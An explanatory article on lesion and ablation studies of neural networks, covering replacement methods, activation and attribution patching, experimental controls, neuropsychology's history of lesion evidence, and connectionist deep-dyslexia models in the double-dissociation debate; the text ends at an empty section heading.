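# Lesion and ablation studies of neural networks: what they show about modularity and editability

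## What it means to damage a neural network

In a lesion study of a neural network, researchers remove or silence part of a trained network and measure which abilities fail. The method and the word "lesion" both come from neurology, but machine-learning researchers more often call it "ablation". In related work, researchers change small sets of a network's internal numbers to try to alter one behaviour, such as the answer to a single factual question, without affecting anything else.

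For example, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) took six large language models and disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one language task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4% on average, while accuracy on reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic, judgments about people and physical objects) fell by less than 0.5%. The result bears on modularity, that is, on whether language and reasoning use different neurons. It provides very little evidence about whether an engineer could repair or alter the models' language without affecting their reasoning, because the researchers only disabled neurons and didn't rewrite anything.

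### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small ones. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The output *a* is the neuron's activation, and *b* is a constant that training sets along with the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error a little. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations depend on the input. No engineer assigns a job to a particular neuron, so researchers have to experiment on the trained network to find out what its parts contribute.

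Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running sum at each token's position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for each possible next token.

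A transformer layer, also called a block, has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. At each position, a head scores the tokens up to that point for relevance and copies over a mixture of information from them, weighted by the scores. Information has no other way to travel from one position to another. The second part is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies *f* to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's original length. Leaving out a rescaling step, one block computes:

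*x*′ = *x* + (the sum of the heads' outputs)

*x*″ = *x*′ + *W*ₒᵤₜ *f*(*W*ᵢₙ *x*′)

A "neuron" in a transformer usually means one entry of *f*(*W*ᵢₙ *x*′). Each neuron corresponds to one column of *W*ₒᵤₜ, and it multiplies that column by its activation and adds the result to the stream. (Many recent models add a gate inside the MLP layer, which changes how the activation is computed but not this last step.) The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, for a total of about 37,000 neurons.

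Each attention head and neuron in a transformer adds its output to a shared sum, so a researcher can remove one and the rest of the calculation will still run. This makes ablation easy to carry out, but the results are harder to interpret because every later component receives an altered sum and may behave differently.

A researcher can damage a neural network by changing its weights or by overwriting chosen activations as it runs. A change to the weights, such as setting some of them to zero, applies to every input and every position until somebody restores the old values. Overwriting activations affects only one run and can be confined to a single token. The two methods are sometimes equivalent. For example, holding a neuron's activation at zero has exactly the same effect as erasing its column of *W*ₒᵤₜ. Often, though, their effects differ. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation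 with the value it would have had on a slightly different question with a different correct answer, so their "disabled" neurons still sent a misleading signal. A stroke is more like damage to the weights. Knowledge editing, which rewrites single facts, also makes a lasting change to the weights.

### Localisation, modularity and editability

People tend to conflate four ideas about neural networks. *Localisation* means that a function or fact depends on a small, identifiable part of the network. *Functional modularity* means that different abilities depend on largely separate sets of components, wherever those components are in the network. *Structural modularity* concerns only the wiring, and means that the components form groups with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. *Editability* is the degree to which someone can reliably change a chosen behaviour,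 in all the contexts where it matters, without harming other behaviours.

Localisation, functional modularity and structural modularity can occur separately. Suppose a small network with 100 hidden neurons can add small numbers and name capital cities. If addition fails when a researcher silences neurons 1 to 5, and naming capitals fails when she silences neurons 6 to 10, both abilities are localised. The network is also functionally modular, because the two sets of neurons do not overlap, but its wiring could still lack separate blocks. If both abilities instead depend on neurons 1 to 5, perhaps because those neurons detect where the question ends, each ability is just as localised but the network is no longer functionally modular. If addition uses fifty neurons scattered through the network and naming capitals uses the other fifty, the network is functionally modular with hardly any localisation.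 Structural modularity can also occur alone. If the researcher cuts the wiring into two nearly unconnected blocks, training may still put half of the arithmetic and half of the geography in each.

If a country moves its capital and somebody wants the network to give the new answer, knowing that neurons 6 to 10 handle capitals may not help much. If the same few weights serve every country, changing them will shift the other answers too. Conversely, in a network with no localisation at all, a tiny adjustment spread over all the weights might change that one answer under every phrasing without affecting anything else.

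The gap between wiring and function also appears in real networks. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compared structural and functional modularity in networks built from sub-networks with more or less sparse connections between them. Three measures of functional specialisation rose with structural modularity, but only extreme structural modularity guaranteed functional modularity. A network with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity. This is a problem for attempts to infer the functions of a network, or of a brain, from its wiring diagram.

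Functional modularity is also a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system functionally specialised if a function consistently recruits only one sub-component, and modular if that specialisation is very pronounced. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a much stricter definition, in which a module is an innate, hard-wired subsystem that works on its own and has access to only a limited part of the information in the mind. In *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) report that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice found this definition too rigid for work with patients and preferred the term functional differentiation, where two subsystems operate at least partly on different principles. Lesions in artificial networks can at best support a claim of the looser sort, because a lesion that spares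 arithmetic, for example, does not show what information the lesioned neurons had access to.

### Where the method came from

Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall proposed that different mental faculties are located in different parts of the brain, and that bumps on the skull reveal the size of those parts. He had no good way to test this. In the early 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens began cutting pieces out of the brains of living animals. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, Flourens started from the irritability of nervous tissue, and the common story that he set out to refute Gall is wrong.

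*Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* (published in English in 1831) describes a pigeon that lost flight, then walking, then standing as Flourens sliced away its cerebellum. It could still see a blow coming and try to avoid it. A hen without its cerebral lobes lived for six months. It stood, walked when pushed and swallowed food put in its mouth, but did nothing unprompted. Flourens concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement and that the cerebral lobes are the seat of perception, will and intellect. He found no further division within the lobes. No matter how he cut them, all the faculties faded together, and animals could recover a faculty after losing it completely.

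The size of the lesion and the choice of test were both problems in these experiments, and both still matter for networks. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* points out that the instruments of the time could not make precise cuts, so Flourens could easily have missed a finer division of labour. He had also not yet tested taste or smell when a committee of the French academy of sciences assessed his work. The committee, in a report written by Georges Cuvier, accepted that the mutilated birds were blind and deaf but doubted that they had lost all sensation, since a bird that rights itself and struggles when held may well feel something. Flourens did the long experiment with the hen partly in reply to the committee.

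Half a century later, such experiments could still mislead. The British physiologist David Ferrier removed part of the parietal lobe in monkeys, saw them stare blankly and run into objects, and concluded that the visual cortex was there. The monkeys did behave as if blind, but his conclusion was wrong. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* reports that Hermann Munk, in Berlin, correctly placed the visual cortex in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain.

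### Single and double dissociation

The most influential lesions occurred naturally. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a condition he called aphemia to the Anatomical Society of Paris. Patients with it understood speech and could move their tongues and lips freely, but could produce only a few syllables, always the same ones. One patient, who was dying when he came into Broca's care, had been unable to speak for twenty-one years. Broca argued that if a faculty "can perish alone" while the faculties closest to it survive, it must be independent of them. He and later neurologists traced the disorder to damage at the back of the third left frontal convolution, a region now called Broca's area.

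Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which a lesion disrupts one function and leaves another intact, a single dissociation. In *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, Damasceno (2010) explains a weakness in Broca's inference from it. One task may demand more cognitive resources than the other. If speaking is harder than understanding, a general loss of capacity will affect speech first, and the patient will seem to have damage to a special organ of speech.

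A patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke published a monograph on ten patients with language disorders. *Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* (Roelofs, 2024) reviews the four who were autopsied. Susanne Rother, aged 75, spoke fluently but used some wrong words and had trouble understanding speech. Wernicke found damage in her left superior temporal gyrus, in or near what is now called Wernicke's area. Rosina Peter, aged 78, understood speech but eventually could not speak at all. Her damage was in the white matter under Broca's area and the neighbouring central gyrus. If the relative difficulty of tasks is the same for everyone, speaking cannot be harder than understanding for one woman and easier for the other. This pattern is a double dissociation, in which lesion A impairs task 1 but spares task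 2, and lesion B does the reverse. Hans-Lukas Teuber named it in the 1950s.

Wernicke thought the existence of the two disorders was "irrefutable proof" of two anatomically distinct language centres, but his cases were less clear-cut. Rother had dementia, her whole brain had shrunk, and Wernicke said his notes on her lacked detail. Of the other two patients who were autopsied, he considered one case unclear, and the other patient had lost both speech and comprehension after very extensive damage. The pattern has held up far better than these cases would justify, and it remains the textbook example.

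Neuropsychologists came to rely on double dissociations because they deal with the difficulty objection. They came to rely on lesions more generally because a brain scan shows only which regions are active during a task. Lesion evidence can identify the regions that are necessary for it, according to Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*.

Damage to one part of a complex system can disrupt a function that does not reside there, so showing that a part is necessary does not locate the function. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein raised this objection early on, and also pointed out that patients often regain abilities after losing the part thought to be responsible. Even double dissociations might arise in networks without separable modules, a possibility that researchers were able to test in small artificial networks.

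### Lesions in artificial networks, and the other "ablation study"

By the end of the 1980s, psychologists were removing units from small artificial networks and comparing the resulting errors with those of patients. Researchers have since used the same logic to study language models, under much better conditions than Wernicke had. Damasceno notes that natural brain lesions are never exactly alike and differ between patients in size and effects. An experimenter can keep an intact copy of a network for comparison, remove exactly one neuron, run thousands of test questions, then put the neuron back and remove the next.

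"Ablation study" has a second and more common meaning in machine learning. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term into the field in the 1970s, in a tutorial on speech recognition. He wanted to know how much each engineered component contributed to a system's performance. Today, researchers typically use ablation studies to judge whether a design choice, such as a source of training data or a type of layer, was worth making. They remove it, train the system again from the start and report how much worse it performs.

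Lesioning a trained network tests whether that network depends on a component, which is different from testing whether the task requires it. For example, removing one attention head from a trained model might ruin its arithmetic, even though a model trained without that head from the beginning could do arithmetic perfectly well because it learned another way to do it.

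## Ways of removing a part, and what each one measures

To remove a neuron from a trained network, a researcher has to replace its output with another number, because the rest of the calculation still uses that value. The choice of number affects what the experiment measures, so two researchers who remove the same neuron but substitute different numbers can reach opposite conclusions about its importance.

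Most studies score a component's importance in the same general way:

Δ = (error of the ablated network) − (error of the intact network)

The error after a lesion can be measured as the share of wrong answers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead counts any departure from the intact model's predictions, so a lesion that changes one wrong answer to another still has a measured effect.

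### What to put in the component's place

A toy network shows how much the replacement matters. It has two hidden neurons, and it outputs "yes" when

*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ − 5 > 0

The first neuron, *h*₁, equals 5 on every input. The second, *h*₂, is +1 on the half of the inputs where "yes" is correct and −1 on the other half. The total is therefore 3 or −3, and the network is always right. Only *h*₂ carries information about the input, while *h*₁ just cancels the −5.

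*Zero ablation* sets the component to zero on every input:

*h*(*x*) → 0

Setting a neuron's output to zero shows what happens when it contributes nothing to the calculation. Zeroing *h*₁ leaves totals of −2 and −8, so the network always outputs "no" and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Zeroing *h*₂ leaves a total of exactly 0, which also always gives "no" and 50% accuracy. By this measure the two neurons are equally important. That is true in a sense, since the network does need a 5 from somewhere, but it would mislead anyone trying to find where the network distinguishes "yes" inputs from "no" inputs.

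*Mean ablation* replaces the component with its average over a reference set of *n* inputs:

*h*(*x*) → [*h*(*x*₁) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*

Replacing a component's output with its mean shows what the network loses when the component stops varying with the input. The mean of *h*₁ is 5, so replacing *h*₁ with its mean changes nothing, while replacing *h*₂ with its mean of 0 still cuts accuracy to 50%. The result also depends on which inputs are used to compute the mean. An average over the test questions keeps whatever the component's outputs have in common across them, such as a signal that the text is an arithmetic problem, while an average over general text mostly removes that too.

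The mean may also be a value that the component never takes, as with *h*₂, which is only ever +1 or −1. *Resample ablation* avoids this by using the component's value on another input *x*′, drawn at random:

*h*(*x*) → *h*(*x*′)

In *counterfactual ablation*, the researcher replaces a component's activation with a realistic value from a different input, chosen deliberately. This second input usually matches the original except for a few words that matter to the task, so the experiment tests whether the component carries the information that distinguishes the two. The second input can be neutral or have a different correct answer. If every "yes" input is paired with a "no" input, replacing *h*₂ in the toy network reduces accuracy to 0%, well below guessing. Li and Janson point out that researchers must design new pairs for each task, and that some tasks have no suitable pairs.

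*Added noise* leaves part of the information in place:

*h*(*x*) → *h*(*x*) + ε

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Adding this noise measures how precise the component's value has to be. With σ = 1, the toy network gets 99.9% right when the noise is added to *h*₁ but only 84% when it is added to *h*₂, because noise of that size sometimes flips the sign of *h*₂.

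*Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson introduced, uses whichever constant does the least harm:

*h*(*x*) → *a*\*, where *a*\* is the value of *a* that minimises the average error of the network with *h* fixed at *a*

Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant, *a*\*, measures the best performance the model could have achieved without that component, with everything else about the model unchanged. No formula gives *a*\* directly, so researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. For *h*₁, any constant above 2 and up to 8 keeps accuracy at 100%, while no constant for *h*₂ gives accuracy above 50%. The optimal constant always gives the smallest Δ among replacements that carry no information about the input, because a random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and the average harm over a mixture cannot be lower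 than the harm from its best member.

The table gives the toy network's accuracy after each of these replacements.

| Replacement | Applied to *h*₁ | Applied to *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% |
| Value from a random input | 100% | 50% |
| Value from a partner with the opposite answer | 100% | 0% |
| Added noise, σ = 1 | 99.9% | 84% |
| Best constant | 100% | 50% |

### Damage to the weights in graded doses

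A *random weight mask* sets a random share of the weights in a matrix *W* to zero:

*W* → *W* ⊙ *M*, where each entry of *M* is 0 with probability *s* and 1 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry of *M*. The severity *s* runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the whole matrix erased), and varying it shows whether a behaviour fades gradually or collapses at some point. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged one weight matrix at a time in five language models of about a billion weights each, at severities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They left the surviving weights unchanged. Multiplying them by 1/(1 − *s*) would have kept the matrix's average output the same but strengthened every surviving connection.

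Different random masks give different results. If a mask cuts each of the toy network's two weights with probability 0.5, both survive one time in four and accuracy stays at 100%. Otherwise it falls to 50%, so the average is 62.5%, which no single mask produces. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) therefore say, in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, that researchers need to lesion a network many times at each severity and average the results. They also describe removing random units, adding noise to the weights and adding noise to the activations, all of which need the same averaging. A fifth kind of damage, multiplying all the weights by one factor between 0 and 1, involves no chance. By convention, researchers leave constants such as the toy network's −5 undamaged.

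In a language model, the random choice of which weights to remove can matter almost as much as the site of the lesion. Roll and colleagues used one mask per condition for their main analysis, then repeated some 75% lesions in one model with five different masks. On simple measures such as output length and repetitiveness, lesions to an attention matrix and to MLP matrices differed by 2.51 units on average. Two masks of the same severity on the same matrix differed by 2.42. When an automatic rater scored the text for language symptoms, the gap was somewhat clearer, with a difference of 0.173 between sites and 0.135 between masks.

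### The out-of-distribution objection

Zeroing *h*₁ ruined the toy network because it produced totals of −2 and −8, which had never occurred. This illustrates the out-of-distribution objection to ablation. Damage can put a network into internal states that never came up in training, so the harm may come from the unfamiliar state and reveal little about what the component normally does.

Li and Janson make the objection more precise by separating two kinds of harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is harm from false information in the replacement. The replacement might make later layers respond as if to a different input, or it might conflict with the other components' values, creating a combination that no training input produced. In the toy network, all the harm from zeroing *h*₁ is spoofing, because *h*₁ carried no information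 about the input. Zeros, means, random values from other inputs and optimal constants all delete the same information, so any harm the first three cause beyond that of the optimal constant must be spoofing.

Realistic values reduce the problem but don't remove it. A neuron's activation from a sentence about Rome is an ordinary value, but it may conflict with the other activations when the network is processing a sentence about Paris. Even the optimal constant carries some risk, because any value a component can take may send at least a weak signal to later layers.

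How much this objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. An engineer who plans to delete a neuron to make a model smaller cares about the total harm, whatever its source. Someone who wants to know what the neuron does has to separate the sources of that harm, which zero ablation alone can't do. Roll and colleagues, who zeroed weights, accept this limitation and describe each lesion as a stress test that does not isolate a component's normal function.

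### How much the results depend on the replacement

The size of an ablation's effect varies greatly with what replaces the removed part. Li and Janson tested each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the harm those three methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing.

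The ranking of components also changed with the method, though less. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which used the same sentences with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation has its own faults, so it is not a definitive standard, but zero ablation agreed with it much less than the other methods did.

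Broad contrasts between groups of neurons seem to depend less on the choice of replacement value. Han and colleagues, who found that lesioning language neurons spared reasoning, compared their usual counterfactual values with means and zeros on one of their six models, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on other tasks of the same kind, with the loss on tasks of different kinds in brackets.

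| Neurons removed | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

In every row and with every method, the lesion harmed tasks of the same kind more than other tasks. The evidence for separate sets of neurons therefore holds whichever replacement is used, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement. Counterfactual values did two to eight times as much damage within a domain as zeros or means, because they push the model towards the wrong answer, as they did when they took the toy network to 0%. Under mean ablation, the effects on physical and social reasoning are much smaller, with losses of under two points.

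There is weaker evidence that the choice of replacement value is unimportant for damage to weights. Roll and colleagues replaced weights in one model with the average of the whole matrix instead of zero and found similar behaviour. But the averages were only about 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced, so the lesion was nearly the same as zeroing. Using the average of a single row or column was a stronger test. These lesions disturbed the model's next-word predictions roughly as much as zeroing did, but the pattern of differences between attention and MLP lesions was only loosely similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means the same pattern).

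Small networks also give mixed results. An earlier group modelled how people store knowledge of objects and reported that cutting connections impaired the naming of everything, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than of artefacts. They took these two patterns as a model of two different brain diseases. Guest and colleagues reproduced the result with one set of training items, but when they used the items from an earlier version of the model, cutting connections made artefacts harder to name than animals. The difference between the kinds of damage came from statistical properties of the training items, such as how many features each category had. In a second network, which modelled routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage except scaling the weights had the same effect.

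### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour breaks without it. The complementary test is for *sufficiency*: the researcher breaks the behaviour first, then puts one component back to its normal state and checks whether the behaviour returns. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the test as three runs of the model:

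1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its stored activation from the first run.

If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries enough information to bring the answer back. Let *D* be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" (these scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities). The share of the behaviour that the component restores is then

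(*D*restored − *D*corrupted) / (*D*clean − *D*corrupted)

which is 0 if nothing comes back and 1 if the answer recovers fully.

A component can be necessary for an answer but not sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose two neurons each signal that the answer is Paris, and either signal is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but restoring one to a corrupted run brings the answer back, so each is sufficient. If the model needs both signals, removing either one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A lesion that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused, especially since later components may compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Removing components in many combinations can reveal such backups, and Shapley values summarise the results by averaging each component's contribution over those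 combinations.

A component is also sufficient only in combination with what the researcher left intact. Both prompts above ask for the location of a famous building, so any component that detects this already works normally in the corrupted run, and restoring it has no effect. The test therefore finds only components that carry information that differs between the two prompts.

How the researcher corrupts the prompt matters as much as the replacement does in an ablation. One method swaps a name, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Another adds noise to the vectors for the name, most famously in causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model recalls a fact. Zhang and Nanda compared the two in GPT-2 XL by restoring MLP layers in groups of five. With noise, the effect peaked clearly when they restored layers around the sixteenth, but with a swapped name the peak almost disappeared.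 Across different group sizes, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping produced the more concentrated pattern.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model out of distribution, and their results for one attention head in GPT-2 small support this. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, this head normally links the second mention of a name to the first, which helps the model identify who receives the apple. When they corrupted the second mention with noise, the link largely vanished and the head appeared to hurt performance. The head did not appear to hurt performance when they substituted another real name instead. They call the evidence tentative, but it shows that the way a prompt is corrupted can reverse a component's apparent role.

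Researchers also test sufficiency on a larger scale by keeping a small set of connections, called a *circuit*, and ablating everything else. The replacement values then stand in for most of the model. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, Li and Janson found that ablating the rest of GPT-2 small with optimal constants gave an error 32% lower than counterfactual values did, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than random values from other inputs. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods suggested. They may be partly right, but their method fits a constant for every ablated part to the task itself. Together, these constants could improve performance on the task, for instance by pushing the model towards names in general, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the circuit.

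### Attribution patching

Testing every neuron by real ablation is very slow. The smallest of the six models that Han and colleagues studied has 40 layers of 32,768 neurons, or about 1.3 million neurons, and each would need its own run on every question. They used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

attributionᵢ = (*z*ᵢ on the original input − *z*ᵢ on the alternative input) × ∇ᵢ*L*

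Here *z*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. *L* measures how much higher the model scores the original input's correct answer than the alternative input's, and the gradient ∇ᵢ*L* is the rate at which *L* changes as *z*ᵢ changes. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all neurons.

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the inputs and influences the answer. Han and colleagues compare "The keys on the table", which needs "are", with "The key on the table", which needs "is". Many neurons respond differently to "keys" and "key", but most of them have little effect on the verb, so their small gradients give them low scores. In the toy network, with *L* as the total before the threshold, replacing a "yes" input with a "no" input gives *h*₂ a score of (1 − (−1)) × 3 = 6 and *h*₁ a score of (5 − 5) × 1 = 0. Both estimates are exact because the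 total is a weighted sum.

Real networks are not plain sums, and a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes from the current activations. Suppose an output rises with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the alternative, the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, even though replacing the 3 with 0 would eliminate the output. If the curve is steep only near the current activation, the estimate is too large. Adding up the scores of separate neurons also ignores cases where one neuron can compensate for the loss of another.

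For this reason Han and colleagues used attribution patching only to choose which neurons to ablate. The large drops in accuracy after ablation confirm that the chosen neurons matter as a group, but they don't show that each one matters or reveal important neurons that attribution patching missed. According to Han and colleagues, attribution patching comes close to the best available method on a benchmark for finding important components, so gross errors are less likely but still possible in a particular model.

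### Controls for a sound lesion study

Removing any thousand neurons will often do some harm, so researchers also need to remove an equal number of random components for comparison. Roll and colleagues erased whole matrices in one model and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen weights. Only the targeted lesions made the model's answers shorter and less varied. Ideally, the random components come from the same layers as the targeted ones, because damage to early layers tends to do more harm.

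Lesions of equal size can still differ in severity. Damage to MLP layers might cause different symptoms from damage to attention only because it disrupts the model more. To control for this, Roll and colleagues paired lesions in two models that changed the next-word probabilities by nearly the same amount. Across 96 pairs, symptom rates still differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points, combined over all symptoms. They tested each lesion on only 20 prompts, so some of that difference must be noise, but unequal severity is unlikely to explain all of it.

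To show that a lesion is selective, researchers also need to test unrelated tasks, preferably ones that the intact model does about equally well. Otherwise one task may fail first only because it is harder, a problem that also affected Broca's inference. Han and colleagues tested 46 tasks, on which average accuracy ranged only from 81% for physical reasoning to 85% for formal reasoning. They also varied the size of the lesion in Qwen2.5-32B. When they removed the top 0.05% of neurons for a task, other tasks of the same kind lost 12.9 times as much accuracy as tasks of different kinds. When they removed the top 5%, the ratio fell to 2.6. How modular a model looks can therefore depend on the lesion size, and a study that reports only one size can't show this.

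Researchers should choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another, because among a million neurons, some will look important on any particular set by chance. Li and Janson fitted their constants for a fact-recall experiment on 60% of the prompts and measured the effects on the other 40%. Han and colleagues went further, testing neurons only on tasks other than the one used to select them. But some of their tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words. Neurons selected on one that also matter for the other may handle only addition, which is much narrower than formal reasoning.

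## Lesions in small systems whose workings are known

Even a carefully controlled lesion study can end in a wrong conclusion, and in a brain or a large language model nobody can look up the right answer. In a system small enough to trace completely, researchers can compare what the lesions suggest with how the system actually works. The first such systems came from connectionist neuropsychology, in which psychologists train a small network on a mental task such as reading, damage it, and compare its errors with those of patients. ("Connectionist" is an older word for models made of artificial neurons.)

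### A damaged reading network

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes replace a word with one related in meaning when reading aloud, such as "ocean" for RIVER. They also make errors based on a word's appearance, such as "sandals" for SCANDAL, and find abstract words like JUSTICE harder to read than concrete ones like TABLE. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, explain that this combination puzzled neuropsychologists because errors of meaning and errors of appearance seem to be separate faults, yet almost every patient who makes errors of meaning also makes errors of appearance.

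In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice produced both kinds of error with single lesions to a network. Plaut and Shallice (1991) describe the network in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*. It converted the spelling of 40 short words into 68 features of meaning, such as whether the thing is alive. Its units fed back on one another, so their activity settled over several steps into a stable pattern for each word, called an attractor. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting patterns that settle into that word's meaning. CAT and COT produced similar starting patterns because they look alike, but training had put those patterns in different basins.

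Damage moves the edges of the basins. The starting pattern for CAT may then fall into the basin for COT, even if letter processing is intact and the lesion is among the units for meaning. Hinton and Shallice found both visual errors and errors of meaning after damage at almost every site, although visual errors were more common when the damage was near the input, and errors of meaning when it was near the output. A neurologist who inferred damage to visual processing from a visual error would often have been wrong about this network.

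Plaut and Shallice then built a larger network to study the difference between concrete and abstract words. They chose 20 words of each kind and paired each concrete word with an abstract one that differs by one letter, such as TART and TACT. Earlier research suggested that people can say more about concrete things than abstract ones, so they gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7.

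A direct pathway linked a word's spelling to its meaning through 10 intermediate units. A second, "clean-up" pathway ran from the meaning units to another 10 units and back, and pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. Further layers turned the meaning into a pronunciation. Before any damage, the network pronounced all 40 words correctly.

Plaut and Shallice cut randomly chosen connections at five sites in the network, making 50 different lesions at each site and level of severity. Averaged over all the lesions, the network read 55% of concrete words and 49% of abstract words correctly. Nearly all of this advantage for concrete words came from damage to the direct pathway. When they cut half or more of the connections in the clean-up pathway, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones.

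This happens because a concrete word activates more meaning units than an abstract word. These units engage the clean-up pathway strongly, so the network can often recover the word's meaning even when the direct pathway produces a poor first version. An abstract word gets little help from the clean-up pathway and depends mostly on the direct pathway. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway therefore impairs concrete words more than abstract ones, while mild damage impairs both about equally.

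Both patterns occur in patients. One man, KF, read 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract ones. Another, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. He could read "inferior" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree", and in 1991 he was the only known patient with this pattern. The network's average gap between concrete and abstract words was much smaller than KF's. Plaut and Shallice accept that they built in the difference between the two kinds of word, but they didn't choose which lesion would cause which deficit and didn't expect the reversal.

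### The dispute over double dissociation

KF and CAV form a double dissociation. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, in standard neuropsychological reasoning such a pattern would count as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. That conclusion is false for the reading network, because it handles every word, abstract or concrete, with the same meaning units and the same two pathways.

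Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, used this result against the common assumption that the mind is made of self-contained components, each dedicated to one function. He also noted that although damage to the direct pathway usually harmed abstract words more, individual random lesions to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite symptoms might therefore have damage to the same pathway and differ only in which connections they lost.

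*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-route network in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm two kinds of word equally on average, but the gap between the two scores varies from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave the first kind of word at least 20 points ahead, and about 23 will do the reverse. If neurologists publish only the striking cases, readers will see a clean double dissociation. A modeller can expose the error by averaging over many lesions, but a neurologist cannot test many different lesions in the same patient.

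John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued that double dissociations in distributed networks were a product of small size. They trained networks on tasks that combine a general rule with some exceptions, as English spelling does. In a small network, a few items can depend heavily on one hidden unit, so a random lesion may destroy either the rule or the exceptions. In larger networks, where each item depended slightly on many units, the double dissociation disappeared. The exceptions failed before the rule, because most of the training items had reinforced the rule. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a fully distributed network does not produce a genuine double dissociation, so finding one is still evidence of some division of labour.

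Their argument deals well with the bell-curve cases, since averaging over more units shrinks the tails. It doesn't prove that distributed networks can never show a double dissociation, and Virginia Marchman's networks for past-tense verbs seemed to lose the regular verbs first. It also doesn't undermine Plaut's main result, because his two average effects came from two different pathways. The disagreement there is partly about the word "module". The lesions correctly indicated that the reading network was not uniform. One part made a first guess at a meaning and the other cleaned it up, but somebody who saw only the lesion results would probably have said that one part read abstract words and the other read concrete words.

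Chater later concluded that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for revealing cognitive structure. He recommended judging each inference from a deficit on its merits, alongside other evidence.

### Comparing lesions with what the units do

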